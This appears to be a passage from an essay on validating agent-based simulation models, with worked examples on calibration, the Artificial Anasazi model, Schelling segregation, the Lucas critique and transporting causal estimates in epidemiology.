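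For example, suppose that in a certain town 70 per cent of the average household's neighbours are like it, and that 10 per cent of households move each year. A modeller tries two values for the share of like neighbours that agents demand:

| Demand | Simulated like neighbours | Simulated moves | J with equal weights | J with weights of 1/16 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 10% | 8² + 0² = 64 | 64/16 + 0 = 4 |
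| 40% | 70% | 13% | 0² + 3² = 9 | 0/16 + 9 = 9 |

With equal weights, the better value is 40 per cent. But suppose the figure for like neighbours comes from a small survey with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the figure for moves comes from a register with a standard error of 1 point. A modeller who weights each statistic by one over its squared standard error will then choose 30 per cent. Both calculations are correct, so a report should give the weights and the reason for them.

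One of the parameter values tried will always fit the data best, even if the model is poor. Calibration therefore tests the model only if the analyst also checks whether that fit is close enough. Even then, quite different parameter values may fit equally well (equifinality).

Economists disagree about how to use data to narrow the possibilities. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) compares three approaches. An earlier version of the survey, by Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta, describes the steps.

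With *indirect calibration*, the analyst starts from broad regularities in the economy, such as the Beveridge curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when there are many job vacancies. The analyst designs the agents to agree with what is known about behaviour, runs the model with many parameter settings and discards those that fail to reproduce the regularity. The remaining settings may reveal what causes it, or imply a new regularity to check. However, a very general regularity may rule out hardly any settings.

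In the *Werker-Brenner approach*, named after the two economists who proposed it, the analyst first uses data to give each parameter a range, which is wide if the evidence is poor. The analyst then keeps the versions of the model whose output is most often compatible with the historical record, and looks for features that all of them share. Werker and Brenner expect these features to hold in the real system too, provided the model contains no crucial false premise. Fagiolo and colleagues praise the approach for taking rival versions seriously, but it needs a great deal of data. They also worry that analysts using it will be tempted to leave out whatever is hard to measure, such as how people think about their decisions.

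*History-friendly* modelling bases a model on the history of one industry, such as computers, using anecdotes and historical accounts as well as statistics. Because an industry has only one history, the modeller may reproduce chance events in it.

Windrum and colleagues add a standard for policy questions that an anonymous referee suggested. Validation succeeds if all the candidate models that the data don't rule out give the same answer to the question. This is close to the fourth premise in the argument about schools, and its advantage is that a model's faults matter only if they change the answer. But the candidates have to include the serious rivals, and the analyst decides which ones to consider.

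### Inputs and behaviour

A test of *inputs* checks the facts that go into a model. For the epidemic model, such a test could compare the simulated class sizes with school registers. If the model passes, its simulated city resembles the actual one in the respects checked, but the program may still combine the facts incorrectly, or the modellers may have left out something that matters.

A test of *behaviour* compares what the agents do with what people do in similar circumstances. The Detroit surveys provide suitable evidence for a model of housing. Interviewers showed people cards depicting fifteen houses, with the respondent's own in the middle, and asked whether they would move into such a neighbourhood. Bruch and Mare report that about 16 per cent of white respondents in 1976, and about 28 per cent in 1992, said they would move into a neighbourhood that was 57 per cent black.

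An agent that passes a test against these cards responds as the people of Detroit said they would in that year, but they may not actually have moved as they said. The interviewers told them to imagine they had found an attractive house they could afford, which many people looking for a home never do. White respondents also saw no neighbourhood that was more than 57 per cent black, so the modeller has to guess how they would have answered beyond that point. Answers also changed between the two surveys, so a rule that was accurate in 1976 was out of date by 1992.

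A model whose agents each behave realistically can still produce an unrealistic city. Bruch and Mare took their agents' preferences from surveys, but their program produced less segregation than those preferences imply.

### Outputs and the Artificial Anasazi

When most people say that a model fits the data, they have in mind a test of *outputs*, which compares the model's overall result with what happened. Even an impressive match may depend on only a small part of the model.

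The Artificial Anasazi model simulates farming households in Long House Valley, Arizona, from AD 800 to 1350. Archaeologists have estimated how many households lived there over the period, and modellers compare the simulated number with these estimates. Each household has five members, needs 800 kilograms of food a year and can store maize for up to two years. It farms within 1,600 metres of its home, and new households split off from existing ones. The harvest depends on the type of land and on how wet or dry the year is.

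Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, replicated the model and calibrated it again. The tables in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* give both the default values and the ones that fitted the record best:

| Parameter | Default | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest adjustment (multiplies every harvest) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Harvest variance | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Maximum age of a household, in years | 30 | 38 |
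| Age at which fertility ends | 30 | 34 |
| Probability that a household splits | 0.125 | 0.155 |

The best fit thus requires harvests that are little more than half the default and much more variable. Janssen then compared the model with a far simpler calculation with no decisions, in which the population always equals the valley's *carrying capacity*. This is the number of households the land could feed, estimated by counting the plots that yield enough for one household. He found that the match with the archaeological record depends on two parameters that adjust the carrying capacity. The agents' behaviour improved the fit only modestly.

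The match is therefore evidence that the valley's population followed the food supply, but only weak evidence for the rules about storing maize, moving house and forming new households. Anyone using the model to ask whether larger grain stores would have kept more people in the valley would be relying on rules that the match hardly tests. Without the simpler calculation, it would have been easy to attribute the fit to the agents' rules.

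The replication also revealed that the program differs from its published description. The description suggests that households use up their maize month by month, but the program works in steps of a year. Janssen followed the program. CoMSES Net, an online library of models, contains a later model based on the Artificial Anasazi in which people have realistic birth and death rates for their age. These rates are better inputs, but the fit to the total population may not show whether they improve the model.

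### Several patterns at once

An analyst can make a test of outputs harder by requiring the model to reproduce several patterns with the same parameter values. Fagiolo and colleagues mention a labour market model that reproduces the Beveridge curve, the Okun curve (which relates unemployment to output) and the wage curve (which relates unemployment to pay).

Matching several patterns is stronger evidence for a model when the patterns are less closely connected. Suppose a wrong model has one chance in five of matching each of three patterns. If the patterns are independent, its chance of matching all three is 1 in 125. If any model that matches one of them must also match the others, the chance is still one in five. All three labour-market patterns involve unemployment, so the chance of a wrong model matching them all is probably between these two figures.

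Passing such a test makes it less likely that the model fits by luck, and it rules out models that reproduce one pattern at the expense of another. Rival models may still reproduce all the patterns. Fagiolo and colleagues warn that a model with enough adjustable parts can generate almost any output. It also matters when the modellers chose the patterns. If they tried ten patterns and reported only the three that the model reproduced, the calculation above no longer applies.

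### Data held back from calibration

Calibrating a model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest prevents the analyst from fitting the model to the test data. If the model passes, its success extends beyond the data used to build it. This is the most relevant test for a forecaster.

A model can easily pass a test on held-back data if those data resemble the rest. In a quiet year, a forecast that next month's unemployment will equal this month's is rarely far wrong, so a model needs to do better than that to be worth using. Held-back data also stop being a test once modellers use them to adjust the model, as the hydrologists did.

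For a long time, few agent-based models of the economy faced such a test. Fagiolo and colleagues, writing in 2006, knew of no agent-based model of technological change and business cycles that had tried to forecast national output outside the data used to build it. Poledna, Miess, Hommes and Rabitsch (2023), in *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, have since done so for Austria, using a simulated economy of millions of agents built from national accounts, census data and records of what industries buy from one another. Its forecasts were competitive with those of two standard kinds of model. One, a *vector autoregression*, predicts each economic variable from the recent values of all of them. The other, a *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* model, derives its predictions from the assumptions that households and firms plan ahead and that supply equals demand in markets.

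This is better evidence than a match with past data, because the modellers had not fitted the model to the figures they were forecasting. But it is only weak evidence that the agents' rules are right, because a vector autoregression, which contains no households or firms, forecasts well enough to serve as a benchmark. Poledna and colleagues also used their model to estimate the effects of Austria's COVID-19 lockdowns, and the rules matter much more for that than for forecasting output in ordinary times.

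Central banks have taken an interest in such models, particularly since the financial crisis of 2007–09. Borsos and colleagues (2025) survey this work in *Agent-Based Modeling at Central Banks*. Much of it is research on the banks' areas of responsibility, such as financial stability, and some of it develops better methods. They also find cases in which banks have used agent-based models in policy work, and they regard these models as a complement to the banks' other models.

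## Possible explanations and actual ones

The Austrian model could forecast output well even if its agents' rules were wrong. To explain an event, however, a model must have the right rules, at least for the behaviour that caused the event. Yet agent-based modellers often treat reproducing a social pattern as a large part of explaining it. The best-known argument for this view comes from Joshua Epstein, who helped develop the Artificial Anasazi model.

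### Growing a pattern

Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, asks how a regularity such as segregation could arise from the local interactions of many different agents, with nobody in overall control. Getting the regularity to appear from the agents' rules is what Epstein calls growing the pattern. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." In symbols, for every pattern x,

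¬G(x) → ¬E(x)

where G(x) means that someone has grown x, and E(x) that someone has explained how it emerged.

According to Epstein's motto, growing a pattern is *necessary* for explaining how it formed. He doesn't apply the motto to why a pattern lasts. A proof that strict alternation is a resting point in Schelling's line arguably explains why an alternating line stays that way, but not how a line could come to alternate.

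If explaining a phenomenon requires growing it in a simulation, a failure to grow it is informative. The environmental rules in the early Anasazi model produced a steep fall in population around 1300, but some households remained, whereas the real valley emptied. Epstein cautiously interprets this to mean that a food shortage does not fully explain the departure, and that institutions or culture probably played a part. But a different rule for when households leave might also have emptied the simulated valley.

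The motto seems too strong for patterns that somebody imposed. White property owners in American cities used restrictive covenants, clauses in deeds that barred black buyers, and a historian can explain part of a city's segregation from those deeds without growing anything. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, allows modellers to include institutions they haven't generated, so long as they don't claim to have explained those institutions. He could also count the historian's account as growing the pattern in words, since he does not insist on a computer, but then the motto would no longer be a reason to prefer simulation.

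Rules that generate a pattern are only a *candidate explanation* of it, and Epstein has repeatedly rejected reading the motto to mean that growing a pattern is *sufficient* to explain it. He gives the example of Barnsley's fern, a set of equations that draws a convincing black spleenwort. The equations draw the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a chunk of root, then more of the tip, and no plant grows that way. When two sets of rules generate a pattern equally well, Epstein wants researchers to choose between them using evidence about individuals, perhaps from psychology experiments.

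### Grüne-Yanoff's objection

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff (2009), in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, argues that models like the Artificial Anasazi do not explain the results they generate. His premise is that a causal explanation must use regularities that are true, or at least well confirmed. A simulation of a car crash qualifies, because engineers have measured the parts of the car and the laws of motion determine how the force reaches the windscreen. The Anasazi model has only the agents' rules in place of those laws.

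One reply is that hardly anything in social science could pass this test. Nobody has laws of depositors' behaviour, but economists can still explain why a bank run started. This is a good objection to demanding a complete causal history, but not to the more modest demand for some evidence for the rules the explanation relies on.

Grüne-Yanoff's next premise is that a good fit does not supply this evidence, because indefinitely many other rules would fit equally well. The Anasazi modellers got similar results when they replaced households with individuals of varying ages. Epstein accepts this premise, so he asks for evidence about individuals.

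According to Grüne-Yanoff, such evidence is not available. Nobody can observe the Anasazi, and small farming societies today differ widely in how much people share and help one another. Experimenters test people under narrow conditions, but the model's rules have to hold as settlers arrive, as the valley fills up, and through the slow decline and final collapse. He adds that if experimenters did cover all these circumstances, they would learn everything of interest and no longer need the simulation.

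That last step does not follow. The Detroit interviewers could have shown people a card for every possible neighbourhood and still not known what would happen to the city once everyone started moving. Evidence is also scarcest for vanished societies, because researchers can interview living people and follow their moves.

Grüne-Yanoff sees little value even in the weaker claim that the model provides a *possible* explanation. Two or three possible histories would bring us closer to the actual one, but a modeller who varies the parameters and rules can produce thousands, with no good way to choose among them. He compares these histories to "Just So Stories". Epstein replies that having many candidates is "an embarrassment of riches, not an embarrassment", and that hurricane forecasters also work with several credible models.

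Thousands of simulation runs may contain only a few mechanisms. In *Understanding with theoretical models*, Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2011) distinguish causal scenarios, which are particular stories, from causal mechanism schemes, which are templates for them. Each run of Schelling's segregation model is a different scenario, but all the runs share one scheme. Ylikoski and Aydinonat argue that a new scheme extends the "menu of possible explanations" and can improve our understanding even of cases that had a different cause. For instance, a historian who knows Schelling's scheme will look for evidence that distinguishes it from discrimination.

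Asking a more specific question can also rule out some possible explanations. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, hold that explanations answer contrastive questions, about why one thing happened rather than another. Grüne-Yanoff considers using such questions to narrow down the possible explanations, but objects that the Anasazi modellers asked only how the history unfolded. Other researchers can still ask why everyone left the valley when a few households could have stayed. If the model is right about the food supply, they can discard every history in which a lack of food alone drove everyone out.

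Grüne-Yanoff accepts that a simulation can offer a *possible functional analysis*, which identifies a function performed in the system but not what performs it. For example, climate modellers once kept a simulated atmosphere stable by falsely assuming that it loses no kinetic energy to friction. They could conclude that something damps disturbances in the real atmosphere, but not what it is. He thinks the Anasazi model doesn't offer even this, because it has no component that empties the valley of people.

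He is right about the Anasazi model, whose fit Janssen traced mostly to the food supply. His argument is less convincing as a general claim about artificial societies, because the evidence for agents' rules varies greatly between models.

### The lesson of Schelling's model

Schelling's model shows that strong segregation can arise without strong prejudice, so we cannot infer from a segregated map alone that the residents are strongly prejudiced. We also cannot conclude from the model that they are unprejudiced, or that landlords treat everyone alike, since prejudice and discrimination would produce a segregated map too.

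Srbljinović and Škunca quote David Lane's warning that "turbulence" in the real world may overwhelm a mechanism found in a model, and that entirely different interactions may produce the pattern. There is good reason to take this warning seriously for American neighbourhoods. Farrell (2008), in *Collective Action and Racial Segregation*, quotes a fellow blogger's objection that segregation was historically "actively enforced and collectively sustained".

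Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, use a survey and a more detailed simulation to address whether the refutation is relevant to actual cities, where incomes differ and people want more from a home than the right neighbours. In the survey, people in Los Angeles filled in the houses around their own in an ideal neighbourhood. Sixty per cent of black respondents wanted at least three of the eight adjacent households to belong to their own group, as did 66 per cent of Hispanic, 72 per cent of white and 75 per cent of Asian respondents.

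The simulated city had three groups of about equal size, two of which had average incomes 30 per cent below that of the third. Households gave equal weight to the quality of the home, the average income of the area and the share of their own group in the 40 surrounding homes. Segregation stayed low when they sought a share of 20 per cent but quickly rose to a high level when they sought 40 per cent, and higher targets added little. In an even mix, about 33 per cent of a household's neighbours belong to its own group, which meets a target of 20 per cent but not one of 40.

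Groups can remain segregated even when people prefer mixed neighbourhoods, if one group is much smaller than the other. Suppose that 10 per cent of a city's households are black and that all of them live in neighbourhoods that are half black, the mix that black survey respondents most often preferred. Only one-ninth of the white households can live in these neighbourhoods, and the rest live in all-white areas. The index of dissimilarity is then 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89, which is close to complete segregation.

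Clark and Fossett claim only that preferences, combined with inequality between groups, have the "logical capacity" to produce high segregation. Their explanation is still only a possible one, but it is better than Schelling's because surveys support its most important input.

### Evidence for an actual explanation

To explain why a particular city became segregated, researchers need to know what its residents wanted at the time, and preferably why. Clark and Fossett argue that the reasons do not affect the outcome, since households with the same preferences make the same moves. This is true in the simulation. But if black families avoided white districts because they expected violence, discrimination partly caused their preference, and an explanation that cited only the preference would omit one of the main causes.

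Researchers can assess the role of income by comparing households of different races that could afford the same homes. If these households also live apart, income is not the whole explanation. An article from the American civil-rights organisation PRRAC concludes that class differences cannot explain persisting segregation, and reports continuing discrimination in sales and rentals. For earlier periods, deeds and court records can help show which districts were closed to black buyers.

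Evidence that fits one explanation better than another is especially useful. In Clark and Fossett's simulation, as in real cities, minorities live apart from one another as well as from the majority. Clark and Fossett point out that theories of discrimination by whites do not predict the separation between minorities. That separation is some evidence that preferences matter, though it would be weaker evidence if landlords had steered each minority to a different district.

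Even with all this evidence, there may be no single answer to how much each factor contributed. Suppose preferences alone would raise a city's index of dissimilarity from 0 to 0.7, discrimination alone would do the same, and both together would raise it to 0.8. Adding discrimination to a city with neither factor raises the index by 0.7, but removing it from a city with both lowers the index by only 0.1. Clark and Fossett report this kind of discrepancy. Because of it, a researcher who gives a factor's share should also state the comparison used to calculate it.

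*Racial Sorting and the Emergence of Segregation in American Cities*, by Shertzer and Walsh, provides some of the evidence that Schelling's model lacks. They assembled neighbourhood data for 1900 to 1930 and studied how white residents responded when black residents arrived. A correlation between black arrivals and white departures could mislead, because white families may already have been leaving a declining district whose falling rents then attracted black newcomers. Shertzer and Walsh therefore used changes in racial mix that did not result from conditions in the neighbourhood. They estimate that white departures in response to black arrivals can explain 34 per cent of the rise in segregation in the 1910s and 50 per cent in the 1920s.

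These estimates describe what happened in actual cities, and they support the idea that people's moves in response to their neighbours had a large effect. They do not establish that the preferences behind the moves were mild, as in Schelling's model, since strongly prejudiced families would also have left. They also leave half or more of the rise to other causes. Shertzer and Walsh conclude that segregation *could* have arisen from white flight alone, which is again a claim about what was possible. In *Why US cities are segregated by race*, they describe discriminatory institutions as "clearly important".

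### Agreement among models

Modellers often defend a mechanism by pointing out that many different models of it give the same result. This is called *robustness analysis*, and Schelling's mechanism, in which one household's move can prompt others, is a good candidate for it. Clark and Fossett describe a mathematical model by Zhang that includes house prices, in which segregation emerges even if white agents only slightly prefer white neighbours and black agents are indifferent. Their own simulation includes incomes and a third group, and its results persist when they change the size and shape of neighbourhoods.

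Write C for the shared mechanism, A₁, A₂, … for the assumptions that differ, and R for a high level of segregation. If C leads to R in combination with each of the other assumptions, then

C and (A₁ or A₂ or …) → R.

A modeller who doesn't know which of the A's is true of a city can still expect R if C is at work there and at least one of the A's is roughly true.

Critics object that nobody can learn about the world just by comparing models. Casini and Dardashti (2016), in *How Theoretical Explorations Explain*, discuss this objection and the view that simple models explain when modellers find out which factor makes the result robust. Robustness analysis can change what a researcher should infer from an observation. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a factor C was present or absent in a city, and gives a city without C a 40 per cent chance of high segregation. Before the analysis,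 she gives a city with C a 50 per cent chance. If she then observes high segregation, she should raise her probability for C to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56 per cent. If she concludes from the analysis that C leads to high segregation 90 per cent of the time, the same observation should raise it to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69 per cent. But if discrimination would have produced high segregation in 90 per cent of cities without C, her probability should stay at 50 per cent.

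Models that agree may also share a false assumption. In the models above, no landlord turns anyone away, and residents never organise to keep others out. If either assumption is false for a city, more models that share it don't strengthen the explanation for that city. Clark and Fossett ran each of their designs 500 times, which guards against chance results from the random draws but not against a mistake common to every run.

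A shared false assumption damages some conclusions more than others. A model meant to test whether preferences could segregate a city without discrimination has to leave discrimination out. But someone who concludes from it that preferences *did* segregate Chicago needs to show that discrimination did not cause most of the segregation there.

The inference is strongest when modellers have varied the assumptions they doubt most over a realistic range and have separate evidence for the ones they kept. It can be hard to tell whether the range was wide enough. Clark and Fossett got similar results when they let households' targets vary around the average. But Xie and Zhou (2012), in *Modeling individual-level heterogeneity in racial residential segregation*, reinterpret survey answers as evidence that white people differ greatly in their tolerance of black neighbours. With those differences included,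 their model predicts less long-run segregation. Bruch and Mare's simulated city also stayed fairly well mixed when both groups had the preferences of Detroit's black respondents. The models therefore support the narrower claim that sorting is likely if most households want more neighbours of their own group than an even mix would give them.

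## Conclusions about the effects of a policy

Unlike a historian explaining past segregation, a council considering a subsidy has to compare two futures, one with the subsidy and one without, and only one of them will happen. A model may match the historical record exactly and still be wrong about the difference between those futures.

### Two models that fit the same record

Suppose the households of a large town decide each year whether to lease a home battery. Each does so with probability a + bs, where s is the share of households that had one the year before. The number a covers everything that makes a battery attractive in itself, including its price, and b measures how strongly people imitate one another. If the whole population mixes, the share changes from year to year according to

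sₜ₊₁ = a + bsₜ

and settles at

s* = a/(1 − b).

Suppose the share has been steady at 40 per cent. A modeller who thinks households imitate one another can reproduce this with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, since 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A colleague who thinks households ignore one another can also reproduce it, with a = 0.4 and b = 0, which makes this a case of equifinality.

The council now proposes a subsidy that adds 0.05 to a. In the model with imitation, the share rises to 0.25/0.5, or 50 per cent. In the model without it, the share rises to 45 per cent. The two models fit the record equally well, but the subsidy has twice the effect in the model with imitation. In that model, households that lease a battery influence others to lease one, and they influence others in turn, so the direct effect is multiplied by 1/(1 − b).

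Any pair of values with a = 0.4(1 − b) would fit just as well. With b = 0.8 and a = 0.08, for instance, the subsidy would raise the share to 65 per cent. Ten more years of records showing a share of 40 per cent would barely narrow the range.

The modellers could learn much more from a disturbance. Suppose a shortage of batteries cut the share to 20 per cent for a year. The first model predicts a share of 30 per cent the following year (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2), while the second predicts an immediate return to 40 per cent. Records from when the batteries first came on the market might also help, since the first model starts with shares of 20, 30 and 35 per cent and the second starts at 40 per cent. But sales of a new product can also grow slowly because few people have heard of it.

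The first year of the subsidy itself would be no use at all:

| Years of subsidy | Share with imitation | Share without imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 47.5% | 45% |
| 3 | 48.75% | 45% |
| Long run | 50% | 45% |

If an evaluator reported after a year that adoption had risen by five points, as the model predicted, the report would be correct regardless of which model was used.

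### Identifying the mechanism

To conclude that the subsidy will add ten points, the council's analyst needs evidence that households imitate one another and evidence of how strongly they do so. The households must also keep following the same rule once the subsidy exists, and any numbers taken from another town must hold in this one.

In statistics, data *identify* an effect when they and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The steady 40 per cent does not identify the effect of the subsidy. In terms of the standard Fagiolo and colleagues took from a referee, the models that the data allow give different answers to the policy question.

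If a map shows that households on streets with many batteries are more likely to lease one, they may be copying their neighbours, or they may simply have sunnier roofs, which would make batteries popular on those streets even without imitation. Sunshine is a *confounder*, a common cause of the two things whose relationship the analyst is studying. Arnold, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *DAG-informed regression modelling, agent-based modelling and microsimulation modelling*, use the example of weight and blood pressure, both of which depend on sex. If sex is the only confounder, comparing people of the same sex removes the problem. For the batteries, the analyst would compare streets with similar roofs, and would have to assume that no other confounder remained.

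A lottery would be more convincing. Suppose a charity picks some isolated villages at random and gives free battery leases to enough households there to raise the share with a lease from 40 to 60 per cent. The analyst then measures what share of the households that got no free lease have a battery lease the following year. It should be 50 per cent if the first model is right (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6), and 40 per cent if the second is.

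According to *Causal evidence in health decision making*, decision models in medicine often take their probabilities from studies that report associations without claiming that they are causal. An analyst who similarly estimated b directly from the map would attribute some of the effect of sunshine to imitation, and so promise the council a larger effect than the policy would have.

Running the simulation with and without the subsidy does not remove this difficulty. *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* suggests that comparing runs on the same agents may bypass the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. But it would bypass the problem only inside the model. Paired runs of the two battery models would give effects of exactly ten points and exactly five, and at most one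 of those is right for the town. Instead of asking what the same households would have done without the subsidy, the analyst has to ask which model describes them, and needs outside evidence to answer.

### Rules that change with the policy

Even if the lottery has established that people imitate others, with b = 0.5, the forecast of ten points may still be wrong, because people may stop following this rule once the subsidy is introduced.

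In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas objected to the statistical models economists used to compare government policies. The models summarised how people had behaved under earlier policies. But people act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can alter the relationships the forecast depends on. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*. In the standard example, unemployment had often been lower in years when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. But once workers and firms come to expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment fades.

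The effect of the battery subsidy depends largely on why people imitate their neighbours. Households may take a neighbour paying full price as evidence that a battery is worth having, and find a neighbour with a subsidised battery less persuasive. If b falls to 0.4 as a result, the share settles at 0.25/0.6, or about 42 per cent, and the subsidy adds two points instead of ten. If b falls to 0.35, the share settles at about 38 per cent, and the subsidy reduces adoption. But if people lease batteries because they like to fit in with the street, b may not change.

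Clark and Fossett could ignore why households had their preferences as long as those preferences stayed the same. An analyst of a new policy has to consider those reasons, because two households that behave alike today may respond differently to the policy.

The rule can also fail because of timing. If the council announces in March that the subsidy will start in January, some households that would have leased a battery this year will wait. Adoption will fall at first, and neither model includes this effect.

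The critique applies to agent-based models as well as models of whole economies if the rules for individuals are fitted to behaviour under the old policy. Such a rule is a summary of that behaviour, just as a national statistic is. In the example above, a + bs was a rule for individuals, and it failed.

Lucas's own remedy was to build models from things that policy is less likely to change, such as people's tastes and the available technology, and to let the people in the model anticipate policy. The dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models that competed with the Austrian simulation come from this tradition. Their weakness is that real households may be much worse at anticipating policy than the households in the models. An agent-based modeller can give agents a way to form expectations and revise them. This is an improvement if people learn that way, but the modeller must then assume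 that the learning rule, rather than the adoption rule, stays the same when policy changes. I know of no general way around this problem for either kind of model, but evidence that the rule in question has held through earlier changes of a similar kind helps.

### Numbers from another population

Councils rarely have the resources to estimate everything locally, so modellers borrow numbers from studies done elsewhere. In *A Comparison of Agent-Based Models and the Parametric G-Formula for Causal Inference*, Murray, Robins and colleagues (2017) used simulated patients with HIV to examine what can go wrong with this approach.

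The effect of HIV treatment is hard to estimate by comparing treated and untreated patients, because doctors may start treatment when a patient's CD4 count, a measure of a type of immune cell, is low. Patients with low counts are also more likely to die, so treated patients can look worse off than untreated ones even if the drug helps. Comparing patients with the same count would remove that distortion, but it could also hide part of the drug's effect, because treatment changes later counts.

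The *parametric g-formula* is a way to deal with this by working forwards in time. From data on real patients, the analyst estimates how each month's count depends on earlier counts and treatment, and how the risk of death depends on both. A computer then generates many patient histories in which everyone gets treatment, and many in which nobody does. For two months, ignoring deaths in the first, the calculation is

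risk(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(death | a₁, a₂, l₁, l₂) × P(l₂ | a₁, l₁) × P(l₁)

where a₁ and a₂ are the treatments under the chosen strategy, l₁ and l₂ are the counts in the two months, and the sum covers every combination of counts. The answer is right if the statistical models are accurate and the data include every confounder.

Murray and colleagues invented their populations, so they knew the true risks. *Causal Inference Using Agent-Based Models and the Parametric G-Formula* (Murray, Robins and colleagues, 2015), an earlier abstract of the study, describes three cohorts of 100,000 people that differed only in how common an unknown trait was. This trait affected both CD4 counts and mortality. The treatment did not prevent deaths. The researchers estimated twelve-month mortality if everyone got the treatment, if nobody did, and if patients got it as often as in the data.

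Both methods were correct when all their inputs came from the population in question. When any input to the agent-based model came from another population, its estimates of mortality were biased, and often its estimates of the treatment's effect were too, although the true effect was zero. The bias in mortality was worst when the model for the high-risk or low-risk cohort took all its inputs from the middle one. Some bias remained when only the direct effect of treatment came from there. In that case, with treatment as in the data, the model put the risk of death at 20.85 per cent in the high-risk cohort and 5.60 per cent in the low-risk one. (These are the biased estimates themselves, not the size of the errors.)

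It is odd that a useless drug can appear to work when the same causes operate in both populations. A simplified example may help. Suppose that frail people have a 50 per cent risk of death and everyone else has a 10 per cent risk, but no doctor can tell who is frail. Without treatment, frail people have low CD4 counts and the others have normal ones. The drug restores everyone's count to normal and saves nobody. In a first town, 20 per cent of people are frail, and a study that assigns treatment at random finds these risks of death:

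| Group in the first town | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| Treated, normal count | 18% |
| Untreated, normal count | 10% |
| Untreated, low count | 50% |

The 18 per cent is an average over frail people and the rest (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10). In the first town, one-fifth of untreated people have low counts, so their overall risk is also 18 per cent, and the drug correctly appears useless.

A modeller applies these risks to a second town, where half the people are frail. A local survey shows that half of untreated people there have low counts, so the model gives untreated people a risk of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10, or 30 per cent, which is correct. It gives treated people, who all have normal counts, the first town's risk of 18 per cent. In fact, 30 per cent die with or without the drug, so the model wrongly shows it preventing twelve deaths per hundred people. The 18 per cent is too low because it comes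 from a town where one in five treated patients with normal counts was frail, whereas in the second town one in two is.

The two methods compared in the study differ less than its title suggests. *ABMs for causal inference*, the code for the study, runs the same g-formula program for both, but the "agent-based" version uses coefficients from a chosen population. Since nothing else differs, the comparison isolates the effect of borrowing coefficients. The simulated patients never meet, so Arnold and colleagues say that the model is closer to a *microsimulation*, in which individuals change state according to set probabilities, than to an agent-based model. A model in which patients infect one another would also need contact rates and transmission rates, and its builders would probably have to borrow some of those too. The study does not show whether interaction would make the resulting errors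 larger or smaller.

Keyes, Tracy and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Based Models*, accept the warning but reply that the same problem affects all of epidemiology. Anyone who uses a trial from Boston to treat a patient in Lagos is applying an estimate from one population to another. Edwards, Lesko and Keil (2017), in *Causal Inference Across Space and Time*, add that people often need to make decisions in places without complete local data. I find this hard to dispute. The g-formula was correct for each cohort because it had that cohort's data, and an official without local data cannot use it that way.

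Such an official can adjust for differences that someone has measured. Suppose the battery subsidy adds 0.08 to a for homeowners and 0.02 for tenants. In a trial town with equal numbers of each, the average increase is 0.05. In a town where only 20 per cent are owners, it is 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.032, and with b = 0.5 the subsidy adds 6.4 points to adoption instead of the ten it adds in the trial town. Researchers call this *transporting* an effect. It works only if owners respond the same way in both towns and tenants do too, a condition the frail patients did not meet.

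Transporting a trial's results to new places can require excluding most of those places. *Mapping the local effectiveness of mass drug administration for malaria* applied a trial's results to areas of Senegal outside the trial. Of the country's 433 communes, the researchers considered only 129 eligible. They excluded 247 because preventive malaria medicine during the rainy season was not standard care there, and 57 because they were more densely populated than the trial site. The estimates for the remaining communes still assume mosquito control, prompt treatment and monitoring like those in the trial.

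### The case for simulating interaction

The best argument for using agents, despite the problems caused by borrowed numbers and unstable rules, concerns what statisticians call *interference*, where one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Vaccines are a familiar example, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect a classmate.

Most methods for estimating causal effects assume no interference, meaning that a person's outcome doesn't depend on who else gets treatment. Each person then has two possible outcomes, one with treatment and one without. With interference, a child in a class of 20 has up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible outcomes, one for each way of assigning a vaccine to the class. No trial could compare them all, so researchers have to assume something about how children affect one another. An agent-based model is a natural way to state those assumptions and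 work out their consequences.

Marshall and Galea (2014), in *Formalizing the Role of Agent-Based Modeling in Causal Inference and Epidemiology*, recommend agent-based models mainly for problems where causes depend on one another and one person's exposure affects others. *Disseminated Effects in Agent Based Models* gives the example of a drug that protects its users from HIV and may indirectly protect their sexual partners. The researchers simulated men in Atlanta who have sex with men, divided them into groups with no partnerships between groups, and randomly assigned whole groups to different levels of drug use or to a control condition. This design let them estimate the benefit to people who did not take the drug, which a trial that randomised individuals might easily miss.

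Feedback in societies is a weaker argument for simulation than it looks, because the usual diagrams of cause and effect can represent feedback over time. *Situating agent-based modelling in population health research* makes the argument about directed acyclic graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never lead back to where they started. The analyst can turn a loop into a chain by drawing a separate point for each date, so that a household's batteries this year influence its neighbours next year, who influence that household the year after. CD4 counts and treatment affect each other over time in the same way, and analysts can handle this feedback with the g-formula.

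The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, who co-wrote the HIV comparison, gives the sceptics' answer in *Agent-Based Models for Causal Inference* (2014). He observes that fields with more complex questions tend to accept a larger role for theory, and that agent-based modelling would shift epidemiology's balance from data towards theory. He suggests the g-formula as an intermediate step. The Atlanta study, for example, relies on theory because no actual men took part in its randomised trial. The indirect benefit follows from the partnerships and transmission rates that the modellers supplied, so it is only as well supported as those inputs.

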